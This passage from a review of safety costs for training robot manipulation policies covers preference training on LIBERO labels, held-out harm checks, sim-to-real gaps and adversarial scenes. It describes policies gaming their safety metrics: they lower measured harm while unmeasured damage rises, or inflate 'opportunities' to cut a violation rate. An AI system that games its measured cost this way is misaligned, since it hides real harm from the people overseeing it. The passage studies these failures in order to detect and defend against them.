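Measured harm falls from 10 to 3 per cent, so the policy would meet a 5 per cent limit. But total harm rises from 20 to 29 per cent, mainly because the robot now finishes more tasks and some of its ways of finishing them cause unmeasured damage.

### Training on a benchmark's own labels

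Fan and colleagues raised the share of safe episodes in LIBERO's spatial tasks from 85.0 to 90.8 per cent with preference training. They used pairs of successful attempts from the same starting scene, one safe and one unsafe. For each pair, training pushed the policy to reproduce the safe attempt's movements more accurately than a frozen copy of the original policy did, and the unsafe attempt's movements less accurately.

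The labels and the test scores came from the same eight constraints, and nearly all of the 202 unsafe successes in the training data violated the same one, bystander displacement. The gain was also concentrated in two tasks, in which the robot picks up a bowl from a small dish or from beside a box of cookies.

| Unsafe successes in the test | Before training | After training, three runs |
|---|---|---|
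| The two bowl tasks, 40 episodes | 24 | 9, 12 and 16 |
| The other eight tasks, 160 episodes | 5 | 2, 4 and 6 |

The test used starting scenes that were not in the training data, so the policy had learned more than a few fixed movements. The study is therefore good evidence that these labels can teach a policy to disturb fewer objects in familiar tasks, but it provides almost no evidence about force, spills or heat. It also doesn't show that the robot broke fewer objects, since the displacement rule doesn't account for how fragile an object is.

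Training can also make a policy safer on one task and less safe on another. A shorter version of the training, which drew pairs at random instead of balancing them across tasks, cut unsafe successes on the small-dish task from 15 to 6 but raised them from 1 to 5 on another task. These numbers are small, but an average across tasks would hide the increase.

Fan and colleagues' ninth constraint, on twisting loads, could serve as an extra test because it played no part in the labels. The test would take little added work, since the LIBERO recordings already contain the signal. On three other policies, the constraint's results had almost no correlation with those of the displacement rule. If preference training also reduced twisting violations, the robot probably became gentler in general. The threshold for this constraint has no good source, but a comparison before and after training depends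 less on the exact threshold than an absolute score does.

### Independent checks of a cost

In *No Free Checker*, a survey of methods for judging robot behaviour, Wan, Yue and colleagues (2026) argue that a score needs to be more reliable for training than for ranking. When a score only ranks finished attempts, its errors tend to average out, but one flawed region can make it unusable for training. Wan and colleagues propose also scoring the policy with measures that played no part in training, and reporting how much of the gain they confirm:

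$$\text{share of the gain confirmed}=\frac{\Delta_{\text{held-out}}}{\Delta_{\text{training}}}$$

If unsafe episodes fall by 6 percentage points under the training cost and by 2 under the held-out measure, the share of the improvement that carries over is a third. A share near zero suggests the policy has mostly learned to satisfy the training cost, and a negative share means the held-out measure got worse.

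The held-out measure needs to detect harm that the constrained cost misses. SafeVLA-Bench and DamageSim can both take their forces from MuJoCo, so both may miss an impact that MuJoCo smooths out. A held-out measure also stops being independent if a team repeatedly uses it to choose the best training run.

The finite-element solver behind ManiPhysicsBench can check a grip-force cost but not a cost for knocks. At its median time per grasp for a boiled potato, checking a sample of 200 grasps would take about 15 hours on one machine.

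People can inspect the real objects or watch recordings. Luo, Zhang and colleagues had reviewers judge 240 videos of their simulated episodes. Reviewers agreed with about 96 per cent of the program's alarms, and the program caught 99 per cent of the episodes that reviewers called unsafe. The researchers treat this only as a consistency check, since a video may not show a brief contact.

A low violation rate in simulation is weak evidence of a low one on a physical robot. Peng and colleagues ran three policies in roughly matched scenes in simulation and on a Franka arm, which gave 12 pairs of results. The correlation between the two settings was 0.91 for success rates but only 0.09 for violation rates. Chance explains some of this difference, because each rate comes from 30 episodes, and a true rate of 20 per cent could easily be measured as anything from 7 to 33 per cent. Differences between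 the scenes, and the use of an operator to judge violations on the arm, may also have lowered the correlation.

*ForesightSafety-VLA* reports safe failures alongside safe successes, which reveals when a policy is safe because it does nothing. Peng and colleagues also separate the episodes in which the robot touched a relevant object. Huang and colleagues count violations per opportunity, where an opportunity is any situation to which a safety rule applies. They found 1.7 to 7 times as many violations per opportunity in failed episodes as in successful ones. This rate suits evaluation better than training, because a policy trained on it could lower it by adding harmless opportunities, such as picking up a tin and putting it down again.

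**Adversarial scenes.** Each SafeStage task has a direct but unsafe solution and at least one safe one, so a robot is less likely to succeed safely by luck than on an empty table. In one task, the robot has to move a coffee can that is propping up a bottle. Across all 97 tasks, 71 per cent of successes were unsafe. Such scenes contain only hazards that a designer thought of. A search could find others, for example by training a policy to do as much damage as possible on DamageSim's scale while keeping the cost at zero. Any damage that DamageSim detected would reveal a gap in the cost.

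Luo, Xu and colleagues also propose a check to run before training. A team using it runs the untrained policy, labels the harmful outcomes independently, and compares their average score with that of the episodes they could replace. If the harmful outcomes score higher, training will probably make them more common. The check was right in all nine of the researchers' studies, and they made seven of the predictions before training. It took 120 to 512 episodes, compared with 5,040 for one training run. With a cost limit, the team would have to repeat the comparison for several values of the Lagrange multiplier, since nobody knows its final value beforehand.

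### Is an imperfect cost better than none?

An incomplete cost can still prevent some harm. In *ContactRL* (2025), a robot that makes contact with people as part of its task exceeded 50 newtons of force in 52 per cent of attempts when it was trained only to reach its target. Adding a force term to the reward cut this to 13 per cent without slowing the robot, though doubling the weight of that term made its movements too cautious. Force readings don't measure the sharpness of an edge, but a robot that presses less hard probably does less harm with sharp edges too.

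The worked example partly supports this reply. Adding the imperfect cost to training lowers total harm from 42 to 29 per cent, compared with training on reward alone. It removes 17 percentage points of the harm it detects and adds between 4 and 5 points of the harm it misses. Training with the cost is therefore better overall than training on reward alone, unless the missed harm is nearly four times as bad as the detected harm. But the robot trained with the cost still does harm in more episodes than the untrained robot.

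The reply depends on a few conditions:

- The missed harm must not be an easy substitute for the detected harm. A cost for force above 200 newtons at the gripper may teach a robot to shove with its forearm if the forearm has no cost.
- The missed harm must not be much more severe. Penalising spilled rice is a bad bargain if the robot learns to avoid spills by gripping a glass hard enough to shatter it.
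- Somebody must keep measuring harm by other means during training, because the cost itself can't show whether either problem has arisen.
- The better score must not lead people to take more risk. If a cost halves the breakage per episode and its owner then lets the robot handle glassware ten times as often, five times as many glasses break.
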